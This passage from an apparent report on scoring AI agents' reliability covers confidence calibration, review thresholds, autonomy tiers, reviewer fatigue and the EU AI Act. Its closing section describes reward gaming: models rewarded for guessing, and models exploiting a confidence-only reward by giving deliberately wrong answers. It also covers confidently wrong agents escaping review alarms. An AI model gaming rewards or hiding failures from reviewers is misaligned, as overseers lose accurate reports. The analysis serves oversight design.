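The alternative to averaging is to set a minimum for every part. *Agentic Product Maturity Ladder V0.1* (McGregor, Nathani et al., 2025) proposes this for MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. An agent must show that it can do a particular task, then that it stays within its role, before it is tested on how it handles uncertainty. In one example, a user in Indiana asks for a flight to Portland, and the agent should ask whether that means Maine or Oregon. At publication, no agent had done well enough on any task processed so far to move past the initial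 research level.

Testing in this order saves money, since few people want a well-behaved agent that cannot do the job. But if the first minimum were 80% success, agent B would fail it and nobody would test the flags that make it useful. Minimums also mean that a small change in one component can greatly change the total score. *AgentAudit* caps its composite score at 30 if security or either of two other critical components scores 29.9 or less. With equal weights, an agent that scores 100 on nine components and 30 on security would get 93, but if its security score fell to 29.9, the cap would reduce its composite score to 30.

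The best compromise is to set minimum scores only for failures the company would not accept however capable the agent is, and to let strong results on the other measures offset weak ones, weighted by how serious each kind of mistake is. Rabanser and colleagues weight their measures equally by default and acknowledge that their choice of measures and ways of combining them is subjective.

### Separate scores for different kinds of task

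Agent A's 90% success rate could hide a large difference between kinds of work. Suppose 80 of the repairs change how invoices look and 20 change the database. If A completes 78 of the first kind and 12 of the second, its success rates are 97.5% and 60%. A company that relied on the overall figure would review the layout changes too often and the database changes too rarely.

*The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for running agents in businesses, assigns trust levels to individual skills instead of whole agents. On the same call, a sales agent could assess a potential customer by itself but only draft contract negotiations, not send them. Only a person can raise a skill's trust level, but an automatic controller can lower it after a serious decline.

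Splitting the score leaves less evidence for each part. The evaluator has only 20 database repairs to judge A on, so it makes sense to separate only kinds of work that differ in difficulty or in how much harm a failure does.

### How much evidence a score needs

An agent with eight successes in eight tasks looks better than one with 89 in 98, but its record is much weaker evidence. A standard way to account for this is to start with a uniform prior, which treats every possible success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After s successes in n independent tasks, the mean estimate of the success rate is

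(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This gives 0.90 for both agents. The evaluator can also compute a 5% lower bound, which the true rate exceeds with 95% probability. The bound is about 0.72 for the agent with eight tasks and 0.85 for the one with 98. In *Earned Autonomy*, Schachter uses two distributions with this mean to argue that uncertainty about an agent is different from distrust of it. A company that decides by the lower bound would give the first agent more test tasks before giving it more freedom.

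An agent needs a longer record to meet a higher standard. With no failures, it needs 28 successes for a lower bound of 0.90, 58 for 0.95 and 298 for 0.99. To reach the highest level in Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), an agent needs more than 99% accuracy and at least eight weeks at the level below, but the framework doesn't specify a number of tasks. An agent that handles 10 tasks a week would complete 80 in eight weeks. If all 80 succeeded, the lower bound would be only 0.96, and the agent would need about 30 weeks without a failure to reach 0.99.

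Minimum standards for severe violations have the same problem. If an agent commits none in 100 runs, its true rate could still be about 3%, which is far too high for a violation like deleting billing tables.

Measuring how often an agent flags its failures takes even more tasks, because only the failed tasks count. B flagged 20 of its 25 failures, which gives a lower bound of 0.64. An agent that succeeds 98% of the time would have to attempt about 1,250 tasks to produce 25 failures, so scoring takes more tasks as agents improve. The example with two agents is also too small for its most important comparison, the number of unflagged failures. A's lead in completed repairs is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 10 and five unflagged failures could easily be.

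These calculations treat the tasks as independent, so repeated runs of one task provide less evidence than runs of different tasks. The evaluator also has to decide how much evidence is enough. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) requires more test scenarios and a higher pass mark for agents with more autonomy, but lets engineers choose both figures.

### Why a score expires

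A trust score describes an agent as it was during testing. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that a claim about reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. It recommends recording any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow and retesting whatever the change may have affected.

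A new model requires retesting everything the agent does, although the evaluator can reuse the tasks. A new harness can affect flags as much as a new model, as it did when researchers gave Codex a separate tool for asking questions and instructions to use it. New tools can change the correct answers, because a task that was infeasible without database access may be feasible with it.

The score can also become outdated if the agent stays the same but its work changes. If database changes rose from a fifth of agent A's repairs to half, its expected success rate would fall from 90% to about 79%. A company with separate results for the two kinds of repair can calculate the new rate, while one with only the overall score would have to test again.

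A trust score should show when its tests were run and which version was tested, as well as when it was calculated, because a new score can be based on old tests. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026) proposes that every trust score include the time it was calculated, and recommends a maximum age that ranges from 24 hours for requests that only read information to 30 seconds for purchases. This makes it harder to pass off an old score as current, but an issuer could still recalculate a score every 30 seconds from tests of a model that the agent no longer uses.

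### Schemes that turn scores into permissions

Some organisations use trust scores to decide what an agent may do. The framework in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lets an agent keep its access rights only while it maintains the required trust measurements. *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy*, from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes a scheme that calculates a score from 0 to 100 over the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy has a weight of 25%, safety, consistency and compliance 20% each, and efficiency 15%. Every new agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, whatever its test results.

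| Tier | Score | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Probation | 0–40 | Read and list information |
| Supervised | 41–70 | Also write, with human approval for high-risk actions |
| Trusted | 71–90 | Execute and modify, with anomalies flagged for review |
| Autonomous | 91–100 | Everything, with checks only afterwards |

The agent moves up only if its score stays at least five points above the bottom of the next tier for the whole 50-action window. It moves down as soon as its score falls to the bottom of its current tier, its safety score drops below a separate minimum, or the system detects an attempt to hijack it with malicious instructions. If people reject 30% of its proposed actions, its safety score cannot exceed 70. Overconfident failures carry double the usual penalty, but none of the five components measures whether the agent asks good questions or declines the right tasks.

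AWS claims that the scheme gives agents the autonomy their records support, but offers no evidence for the weights or the boundaries between tiers. Under the published figures, an agent with 84% accuracy scores 96 and qualifies for the top tier, if accuracy is the percentage of correct actions and the other four components are perfect. It can stay there until its accuracy falls to 64%. If its accuracy suddenly dropped from 100% to 60%, the score alone would take about 45 more actions to move it down a tier. In Barkan and colleagues' coding tests, a single repair could take 70 tool calls, so a window of 50 actions might not cover one task.

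A rule that lowers an agent's level only after a sharp drop in its score can also miss a gradual decline. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) simulates such a policy, with a threshold of more than 0.10 in one step. After a sudden decline, the agent kept too much authority for an average of 0.8 out of 20 time intervals. When the same decline took 5 to 20 intervals, this rose to between 15.9 and 18.9, compared with about 10 for a policy that reacted to three low scores in a row. AWS's boundaries should catch a gradual decline eventually, because they depend on the score itself and not on how fast it falls. Shihab and colleagues say they did not calibrate their weights and thresholds on real data either.

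No standards body has adopted any of the scoring schemes described here. Sharif's *ATTP* (2026) and Hood's proposal are both Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. *ATTP*, which expires on 5 December 2026, gives 20% of the score each to verified code, past success, consistent behaviour, time in service and freedom from anomalies. None of these directly measures how well an agent predicts its own failures.

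The draft has five levels, from no payments to payments of up to $50,000. To reach the top level, an agent needs 90 days and 500 successful actions at the level below, no anomalies, and approval from the person or organisation responsible for it. This record is longer than AWS's 50 actions, but the level below caps payments at $1,000. The record is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will handle payments 50 times as large, which may involve different checks and mistakes.

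Some of the draft's numbers also undermine its purpose. Each successful action adds 0.5 points, and the formula caps only the total score. After 200 successes without a penalty, an agent would have the maximum score regardless of its five components, although it would still have to meet the other conditions for promotion. An agent loses up to 30 points for being inactive but gets them back when it resumes work, which is when the company would most need the warning.

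A company can reasonably use the trust score to set an upper limit on an agent's autonomy, then choose a level within that limit based on how serious a mistake would be. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a deliberate design decision, separate from the agent's capability.

### Is a single number worth having?

A single score can hide where an agent is failing. AWS's formula can give 91 points to an agent that gets more than a third of its actions wrong. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes separate results. They show that the newest models break far fewer rules but that wrong charges and refunds are still the most common violation, which a company planning to automate refunds could not learn from an average.

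Ten separate scores are hard to compare across many agents, so *AgentAudit* calculates a composite and publishes it with every component and how certain each one is. Hood also recommends showing the components and warns against simple averages, because a low score on an essential component should dominate the result. Sharif instead prohibits the public version of the score from revealing its components. A company that receives only a score of 67 cannot tell whether the agent is new or makes mistakes.

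A single trust score is useful for sorting a long list of agents or noticing that one of them has changed. It is not enough on its own to justify granting permissions, because two agents with the same score can fail in completely different ways.

### A template for reporting a score

A useful report gives enough detail for another company to judge whether the results apply to its own work. It should also list what the evaluator did not test, since readers may otherwise assume the agent passed those tests. The example below uses agent B, with an invented configuration and dates. Bounds are at the 95% level.

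| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration | Model, harness, tools and permissions, with test dates | Model 2.1, harness 14, access to a copy of the billing system; 9–20 November 2026 |
| Tasks | Source, kinds of task, number of tasks and runs | 100 past billing repairs, one run each |
| Success | Definition of success and success rate | Tests pass and an engineer approves; 75% (at least 67%) |
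| Confidence | When the agent gave its estimates, Brier score beside that of a constant estimate, AUROC | After each run; 0.113 against 0.188; 0.83 |
| Flags | Share of failures flagged | 80% (at least 64%) |
| | Share of flags that marked a failure | 67% (at least 51%) |
| | Unflagged failures per 100 tasks | 5 (at most 10) |
| Refusals | Wrong attempts and over-refusals, with the gains and losses the agent was told | Not tested |
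| Severe violations | Number and upper bound | 0 in 100 runs (at most 3%) |
| Combined score | Formula, weights and minimums, if there is one | None |
| Expiry | Changes that require new tests, and the latest date for retesting | Any change to the model, harness, tools or kinds of repair; 20 February 2027 |

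## Using the score to direct human attention before failure

A company can learn from an agent's record how often work succeeds when the agent reports 0.95 confidence. To prevent failures, the company has to use that knowledge to decide, for each piece of work, whether a person should look at it before it takes effect.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a failure that goes through costs L, a review costs c, and a reviewer catches a failure with probability h. If the work succeeds with probability p, the expected loss without a review is (1 − p)L. With a review, the company pays c and still loses L whenever the work is bad and the reviewer misses it, for an expected cost of c + (1 − h)(1 − p)L. The review is therefore the cheaper choice when

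h(1 − p)L > c

which is the same as p < 1 − c/(hL). If L is $100, c is $5 and h is 0.8, the company should review the work when p is below 0.9375. A perfect reviewer would raise the threshold to 0.95, as in Chow's rule, and one who catches only half of the failures would lower it to 0.90. A reviewer who catches 5% or fewer is never worth paying for.

The rule depends on the real chance of success, which may be far from the agent's estimate. Suppose the agent says 0.95 for work that succeeds 60% of the time. By that estimate, a review seems to prevent 0.8 × 0.05 × $100 = $4 of losses, $1 less than it costs, so the company skips it. The review would actually have prevented $32 of losses on average, so skipping it wastes $27. The opposite mistake is cheaper. If an agent says 0.90 when the real chance is 0.99, it triggers a $5 review that prevents only $0.80 of losses, wasting $4.20. With these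 figures, an unnecessary review never wastes more than $5, while skipping a needed one can waste up to $75. A company with enough past results can avoid much of this waste by recalibrating the agent's estimates before applying the rule.

The rule also leaves out the cost of redoing good work that a reviewer wrongly rejects. If reviewers reject 5% of good results, and redoing each rejected result costs $20, the threshold falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93.

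### Actions nobody can undo

Many mistakes are cheap to reverse. If a reviewer can undo a bad change afterwards at a cost of u, a late review is worthwhile when h(1 − p)(L − u) > c. Restoring an invoice layout might cost $10, so a review the next morning is nearly as good as one beforehand and doesn't hold up the agent. For a payment the company can never recover, u is as large as L, so a late review saves nothing.

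Irreversible actions also tend to risk losses so large that no confidence estimate can justify skipping review. Suppose deleting the wrong billing tables, with no backup, would cost $100,000. With the same c and h, the company should review the deletion unless p is above 0.99994. By the earlier method for lower bounds, the agent would need about 48,000 consecutive successful deletions to show that it meets this standard.

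A company should list the irreversible actions an agent can take and require approval for each, however confident the agent is. It can shorten the list by making some actions reversible, for example by taking a backup first or holding payments for a day. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists flagging irreversible actions among the forms of oversight that major agent platforms now offer beyond approving or rejecting an action. On AWS's Bedrock Agents, for instance, a person can also change an action's parameters before it runs, which is useful when only the amount of a payment is wrong.

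### Ranking cases when reviewers are scarce

The threshold identifies the reviews worth paying for, but the staff may not have time to do them all. Suppose a reviewer has 20 minutes, review time costs $0.50 a minute, and four pieces of work are waiting, all worth the cost of review.

| Work | Chance of success | Cost of a failure | Review time | Loss prevented | Per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
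| Change to a supplier's bank details | 0.95 | $2,000 | 10 minutes | $80 | $8.00 |
| Refund | 0.90 | $500 | 10 minutes | $40 | $4.00 |
| Invoice layout | 0.60 | $100 | 10 minutes | $32 | $3.20 |
| Monthly report | 0.50 | $100 | 20 minutes | $40 | $2.00 |

A reviewer who works down the last column checks the bank details and the refund, which prevents $120 of losses on average. A reviewer who starts with the lowest-confidence item spends all 20 minutes on the report and prevents $40.

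If every failure cost the same and every review took equally long, only the order of the estimates would matter, and an agent with a good AUROC could be badly overconfident without doing harm. When the stakes differ, calibration matters too. If the agent reported 0.99 for the bank details, that review would seem to prevent only $16 of losses and would rank last, even though it is the most valuable.

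### When several agents have questions for one person

Finished work can often wait for a reviewer, but an agent waiting for an answer may lose time or find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent handles a purchase but doesn't know one requirement, such as the latest acceptable delivery date. In each period it can search old records, do work that doesn't depend on the answer, or send a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers one question per period.

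For an agent with no other work left, Wang and colleagues prove that an optimal policy uses two thresholds. Both count failed searches, so neither is a confidence level. The agent searches until it reaches the first threshold and then asks. While it waits for the person, it continues searching until it reaches the second. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

q(k) = r · s · (1 − s)^k / [1 − r + r · (1 − s)^k]

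Here r is the chance that the records contain the answer, and s is the chance that one search finds it if they do. Each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there. After asking, the agent should search again while the person is away if

q(k) · (e + w/a) > d

where e is the cost of the person's answer, w the cost of each period of delay, a the chance that the person is available in a period, and d the cost of a search. A successful search saves the answer and an average wait of 1/a periods.

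In one of the paper's examples, r is 0.6, s and a are 0.5, e and w are 1, and d is 0.1. With these values, an agent that has already asked should keep searching until five searches have failed. An agent that hasn't asked yet should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting the person is 1.5 or less, after three failures if it is 8, and after six if it is 60. The threshold for asking can therefore be lower or higher than the threshold for stopping the search.

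An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner than an idle one, because the person can answer while the agent works. In one example, the chance that the person has to answer rises from 0.50 to 0.75 when the agent has one unit of extra work. A company that judges agents by how rarely they ask would penalise them for asking sooner, even though it is optimal.

Wang and colleagues also prove that no score computed from each task alone can always identify the question to answer first. Suppose task A is urgent, but its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't. With only these two tasks, the person should answer A first. Adding a task C that only the person can resolve reverses the order. The person should then answer B while A's agent searches, because the agent will probably find the answer and leave the person free for C. Choosing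 the wrong question first is 0.6% worse than the best choice with two tasks and 4% worse with three, so a simple ranking is close to optimal in this example. Answering the most urgent question first is optimal when only the person can resolve the remaining questions and the agents have no other work. Finished work waiting for review is closer to this situation, so a ranking like the one in the table suits reviews better than questions.

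### When to hand over partway through a task

An agent may also detect during a task that it is likely to fail. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, August 2026) derives a rule for when a small model should hand its task to a stronger one. The same arithmetic could apply to handing a task to a person, although Shaikh tested it only with models.

Let b be the small model's current chance of success, S the stronger model's chance, H the cost of handing over, m the cost of each further step and n the number of steps left. Finishing the task alone costs nm + (1 − b)L on average, while handing over costs H + (1 − S)L. Handing over is cheaper when

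b < S − H/L + nm/L

With S at 0.9, H at 0.15, L at 1 and m at 0.002, the threshold falls from about 0.83 with 39 steps left to 0.75 at the end.

This rule hands over too early because it doesn't account for what the agent could learn from one more step. The optimal rule does, by working backwards from the last step. In Shaikh's simulation, its threshold starts at 0.02, rises slowly to 0.08 and jumps to 0.75 at the end. The simpler rule handed over 62% of the tasks at the first step and reached 93.4% accuracy, while the optimal rule reached 96.0% with less computation. Taking another step before handing over makes sense only if that step does no harm, which rules out a step that deletes the billing tables.

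The two papers support their conclusions with different kinds of evidence:

| Paper | Proofs | Simulations | Real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Two search thresholds for an agent with no other work; no task-by-task score always ranks questions correctly | 864 sets of three or four tasks. A method that estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other came within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost on average, and cost 18% to 31% less than three simple rules | Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol made purchasing decisions with a scripted person. The method saved 11% over ignoring competition for attention when the person was rarely available and searches were expensive |
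| Shaikh | The optimal rule is a threshold on b at each step, if the signals are independent given the outcome; errors in b limit the extra cost of a bad decision | 40,000 tasks. The optimal rule handed over 40% of them | 257 Python problems with two Qwen models. A fixed threshold raised accuracy from 62.3% for the small model alone to 74.7% |

The tests on real models are narrow. Wang and colleagues used ten sets of tasks in each setting, and the 11% saving had a standard deviation of 27 percentage points. When the person was always available and searches were expensive, their method saved nothing compared with ignoring the competition. Their agents made no mistakes and the scripted person was always right, so the tests cannot show what happens when an agent guesses.

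Shaikh has so far tested only the fixed threshold on real models, not the optimal rule. The threshold used about as many tokens in total as the small model alone, but this count weights all tokens equally, even though the larger model's are more expensive. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 problems that the small one failed, so handing those over would not have solved them.

### Compared with approving everything or investigating incidents

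A company could instead have people approve every action, or investigate only after something has gone wrong. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks. On 800 of them it has a 0.98 chance of success, and on the other 200 it has a 0.60 chance, so it fails 96 in all. With a $5 review and a $100 loss per failure, the average results are:

| Form of oversight | Reviews | Failures that get through | Reviews plus losses |
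|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate incidents only | 0 | 96 | $9,600 |
| Approve everything, h = 0.8 | 1,000 | 19 | $6,920 |
| Approve everything, h = 0.5 | 1,000 | 48 | $9,800 |
| Review the 200 doubtful tasks, h = 0.8 | 200 | 32 | $4,200 |
| The same, but with 40 of the failures moved to the confident group | 200 | 64 | $7,400 |

If the estimates are good, reviewing only the 200 doubtful tasks is the cheapest option. It lets more failures through than reviewing all 1,000 with the same care, but it takes a fifth of the reviews, and the other 800 tasks go ahead without waiting for a person. Experienced Claude Code users seem to work similarly, approving fewer steps individually but interrupting more often.

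The third row covers the case where approving everything makes reviewers less careful and h falls to 0.5. The company then spends more than it would have lost with no reviews. Reviewing only doubtful work may help reviewers stay alert, because 40% of what they see is bad, compared with less than 10% when they see everything.

In the last row, the agent is confident about 40 more of its failures, and nothing draws a reviewer's attention to them. Proactive oversight then costs more than approving everything carefully. The confident group's success rate is now 93%, just below the 93.75% threshold, so the company should review the whole group, but it won't discover this from the agent's estimates.

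Confident errors can reduce the number of alarms even as accuracy falls. In Shaikh's simulation, when the signals from 30% of the failing tasks resembled those from successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7% and the share of tasks handed over fell from 47% to 37%. A supervisor who watched only the number of alarms would have thought the agent was improving. Investigating incidents is still necessary because it can reveal failures that raised no alarm.

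### Does it help to show people the AI's confidence?

A company can use confidence scores to choose which cases people review, and it can also show the scores to the reviewers. Experiments support the first use much more than the second.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had an AI system and online workers check 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini for factual accuracy. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of its repeated answers that agreed, which matched its accuracy fairly well. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the workers' majority vote 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the workers were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Using the workers' judgments for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cutoff using the same sentences,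 so the gain may be slightly smaller on new ones.

They then gave different groups of workers different parts of the AI's output. When workers saw only its search results and selected quotations, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and no worse on those it had misjudged. Combining the AI's judgments on uncertain sentences with those of workers who had this evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. But when workers saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they did worse than unaided workers on the sentences it had misjudged. In a later round, when the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and the full output with verdict and confidence made them less accurate.

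A company can therefore use low confidence to send a billing repair to a reviewer, and show the reviewer the changed code and test results but not the agent's verdict. These experiments also give a rough idea of h. Without help, individual workers were right on 61.5% of the uncertain sentences that the AI had misjudged. They were also wrong on more than a quarter of the uncertain sentences that it had judged correctly, so reviewers may reject a lot of correct work. A professional reviewer should do better on familiar software, but a company shouldn't assume that h is 0.8 without measuring it.

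People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI if they get feedback. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people guessed from an AI's stated confidence whether its answers were correct. In the group with an overconfident AI, people's accuracy over 50 answers rose from 55% on the first ten to 87% on the last ten. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers at first and 19% by the end.

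The conditions for learning were unusually good. People found out after every answer whether they had been right, and the AI's confidence separated right from wrong answers so well that a perfect observer could have judged 97% correctly. Even so, in the group where higher confidence meant lower accuracy, 44% of people failed to learn the pattern. Most agents' estimates are far less informative, and a reviewer who approves a bad repair may not find out for weeks.

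Other results suggest that displaying more information may not help much. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which seeing a model's confidence helped people calibrate their trust but did not by itself improve joint decisions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing answers from an AI they knew was right about 76% of the time. Adding explanations made them more confident but no more accurate. They relied on the AI too little, so hiding its answers would not solve the problem.

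### How oversight can wear down the people who do it

In August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents damages the abilities people need to do it well. Agents produce plans, tool calls and results faster than anyone can follow. They also ask for approval so often that people stop reading what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue. People also get less practice at the work itself, so a developer who rarely repairs billing code will find it harder to recognise a bad repair. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983: the better a machine does the routine work, the less prepared its operator is to take over in the rare cases that need a person.

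*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this process oversight saturation and warns that it can continue unnoticed for a long time before anything fails. In the review rule, h falls while the number of completed reviews stays the same, so the company's records look normal.

Mitchell and colleagues' position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of work, such as writing essays with a language model. It also cites research on experienced developers who supervise coding agents. Some developers treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, or assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. The research shows that people take shortcuts, but it doesn't measure how quickly their skills decline or how much h falls.

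Mitchell and colleagues dispute the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions in a plan already under way. Li and Steyvers' experiment suggests that people can adapt, but only with quick feedback, which reviewers of long tasks seldom get.

The paper recommends using several remedies together:

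| Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|
| Reviewers adopt the agent's view | They record their own judgment before they see the agent's recommendation |
| A consequential action passes unnoticed | The agent cannot continue until somebody explicitly verifies it |
| There are too many requests | The agent completes a unit of work and presents all its changes together; software checks whatever needs no judgment |
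| Reviewers get tired | They take enforced breaks and rotate between tasks |
| Reviewers lose skill | They regularly do the work without AI |
| Reviewers have reasons to approve | The company drops targets for volume and chooses reviewers who don't benefit from approval |

Mitchell and colleagues have not tested this combination on people who oversee agents. Some remedies also conflict with other goals. Presenting changes together reduces interruptions but comes too late for irreversible actions, which need approval one at a time. Recording a judgment first takes longer, so it raises the cost of a review, c, as well as h. If h rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and c from $5 to $7, the overall cost of the 200 doubtful tasks falls by $2,000.

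### Random audits of confident work

If people review only doubtful work, the company learns little about the work the agent is confident about, so they should also review a random sample of that work. As related checks, Mitchell and colleagues recommend re-examining past decisions and planting known errors to see whether reviewers catch them.

In the earlier example, auditing 5% of the 800 confident tasks would take 40 reviews and cost $200. If 2% of those tasks fail, the audits prevent $64 of losses on average, for a net cost of $136. If 7% fail, they prevent $224, more than they cost. With only one batch, the company can't easily tell which failure rate it has, because a reviewer with an h of 0.8 would find about one failure at 2% and two at 7%. The difference is clear after ten batches, when the expected numbers are about six and 22.

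The company also has to allow for failures that the audits miss. If reviewers find 22 failures in 400 audits and h, the share of failures they catch, is 0.8, the true failure rate is about 22 / (400 × 0.8), or 6.9%. The company can estimate h by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, but a small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the 95% confidence interval for h is about 0.36 to 0.81. The planted errors should also resemble the agent's real ones, since a reviewer who spots a misspelled heading may still miss a double charge.

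Audited work should look the same to reviewers as any other work, without the agent's confidence or a label that marks it as an audit. Otherwise they may check it less carefully because they expect it to be good, or more carefully because they know it is a test. Planted errors are a form of workplace surveillance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the results to judge staff performance. It is fairer to respond to missed errors with a break or more training. The company must also remove every planted error before the work takes effect.

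### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
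- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

For some biometric identification systems, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement.

Article 14 does not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July 2026, amended the Act and postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. An agent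 that only repairs billing software would probably fall under neither category.

Article 14 doesn't prescribe a trust score, a review threshold or a minimum for how many failures reviewers must catch, though a company could use a score or threshold to match its oversight to the risk. Making people aware of automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. Jain and colleagues warned their workers in several places that the AI's information could be misleading, but those who saw its verdict and confidence still relied on it too much. A company preparing for the new rules should therefore measure how many errors its reviewers catch, as well as train them to expect errors.

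## Training for a better score, and how scores get gamed

Developers can train an agent to give better estimates and to decline the right tasks. But training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded, and most benchmarks already reward guessing.

### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model is certain to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a 25% chance on each of the other 40. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing, the model scores 60 by admitting ignorance on those 40 and averages 70 by guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine was SWE-bench, where an agent that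 reports it cannot fix a fault gets the same zero as one that submits a bad patch and calls it finished.

A penalty for errors changes the best policy. By the earlier rule for attempting a task, if a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one costs L, guessing pays only when the chance p of being right is high enough:

p > L / (1 + L)

With penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points per wrong answer, answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9 respectively. At a penalty of 3, the model that abstains when unsure still scores 60, but the one that guesses gets 70 right and 30 wrong and scores −20. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, since a model cannot adjust to a penalty it hasn't been given.

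*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* tested this idea on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using 4,326 factual questions. The researchers added a simple safeguard in which the model answered twice and declined if it judged the answers inconsistent. When the prompt did not mention scoring, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered every model's accuracy, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%. A developer competing on accuracy would therefore have left the safeguard out. But with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

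When the prompt stated the scoring, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the researchers used a version that chose the better of the two answers instead of declining.) Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Telling a model the scoring is therefore not enough if it overestimates its chance of being right.

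### Paying for accurate confidence

Developers can also have the model state its confidence and include that in the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used

R = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The second term is the Brier penalty. A correct answer at 0.9 confidence earns 0.99. A wrong answer earns −0.81 at 0.9 confidence but only −0.04 at 0.2.

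If a model has a chance p of being right and reports p as its confidence, its expected score is p − p(1 − p), or p². Since p² rises with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating its true chance. If the Brier penalty were the whole reward, an answer with a 0.6 chance would lose 0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence would lose nothing. Damani and colleagues warn that larger models in particular may exploit such a reward.

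Not every proper scoring rule can replace the Brier penalty. The logarithmic rule subtracts −ln c for a correct answer and −ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the reported confidence, so the penalty has no upper limit. If a correct answer is worth one point before the penalty, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct would score higher on average by deliberately giving a wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

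The combined reward also barely increases with improvement on very hard tasks, because p² is almost flat near zero. Raising the chance of success from 2% to 5% adds only 0.002 to the expected reward, compared with 0.03 if the reward counted correctness alone. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving correctness more weight than the confidence term. The paper gives correctness twice the weight, which makes the expected reward p + p² plus a constant.

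Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. To make uncertainty common, they first removed some or all of the necessary evidence from two-thirds of the questions. The table shows results on ordinary HotpotQA questions and the average ECE on six other question sets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
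| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Training for correctness alone made calibration worse on the other question sets, while the combined reward improved it with almost no loss of accuracy on HotpotQA. Much of the improvement may come from learning the base rate, since a constant estimate of 0.62 would have a Brier score of about 0.24. But the AUROC of 0.69 shows that the model also learned to tell some of its right answers from its wrong ones. On mathematics problems, the separate classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

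Prompting reduced calibration error much less than training did. Telling the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the combined reward had an ECE of 0.09 even without that analysis.

### From single answers to whole tasks

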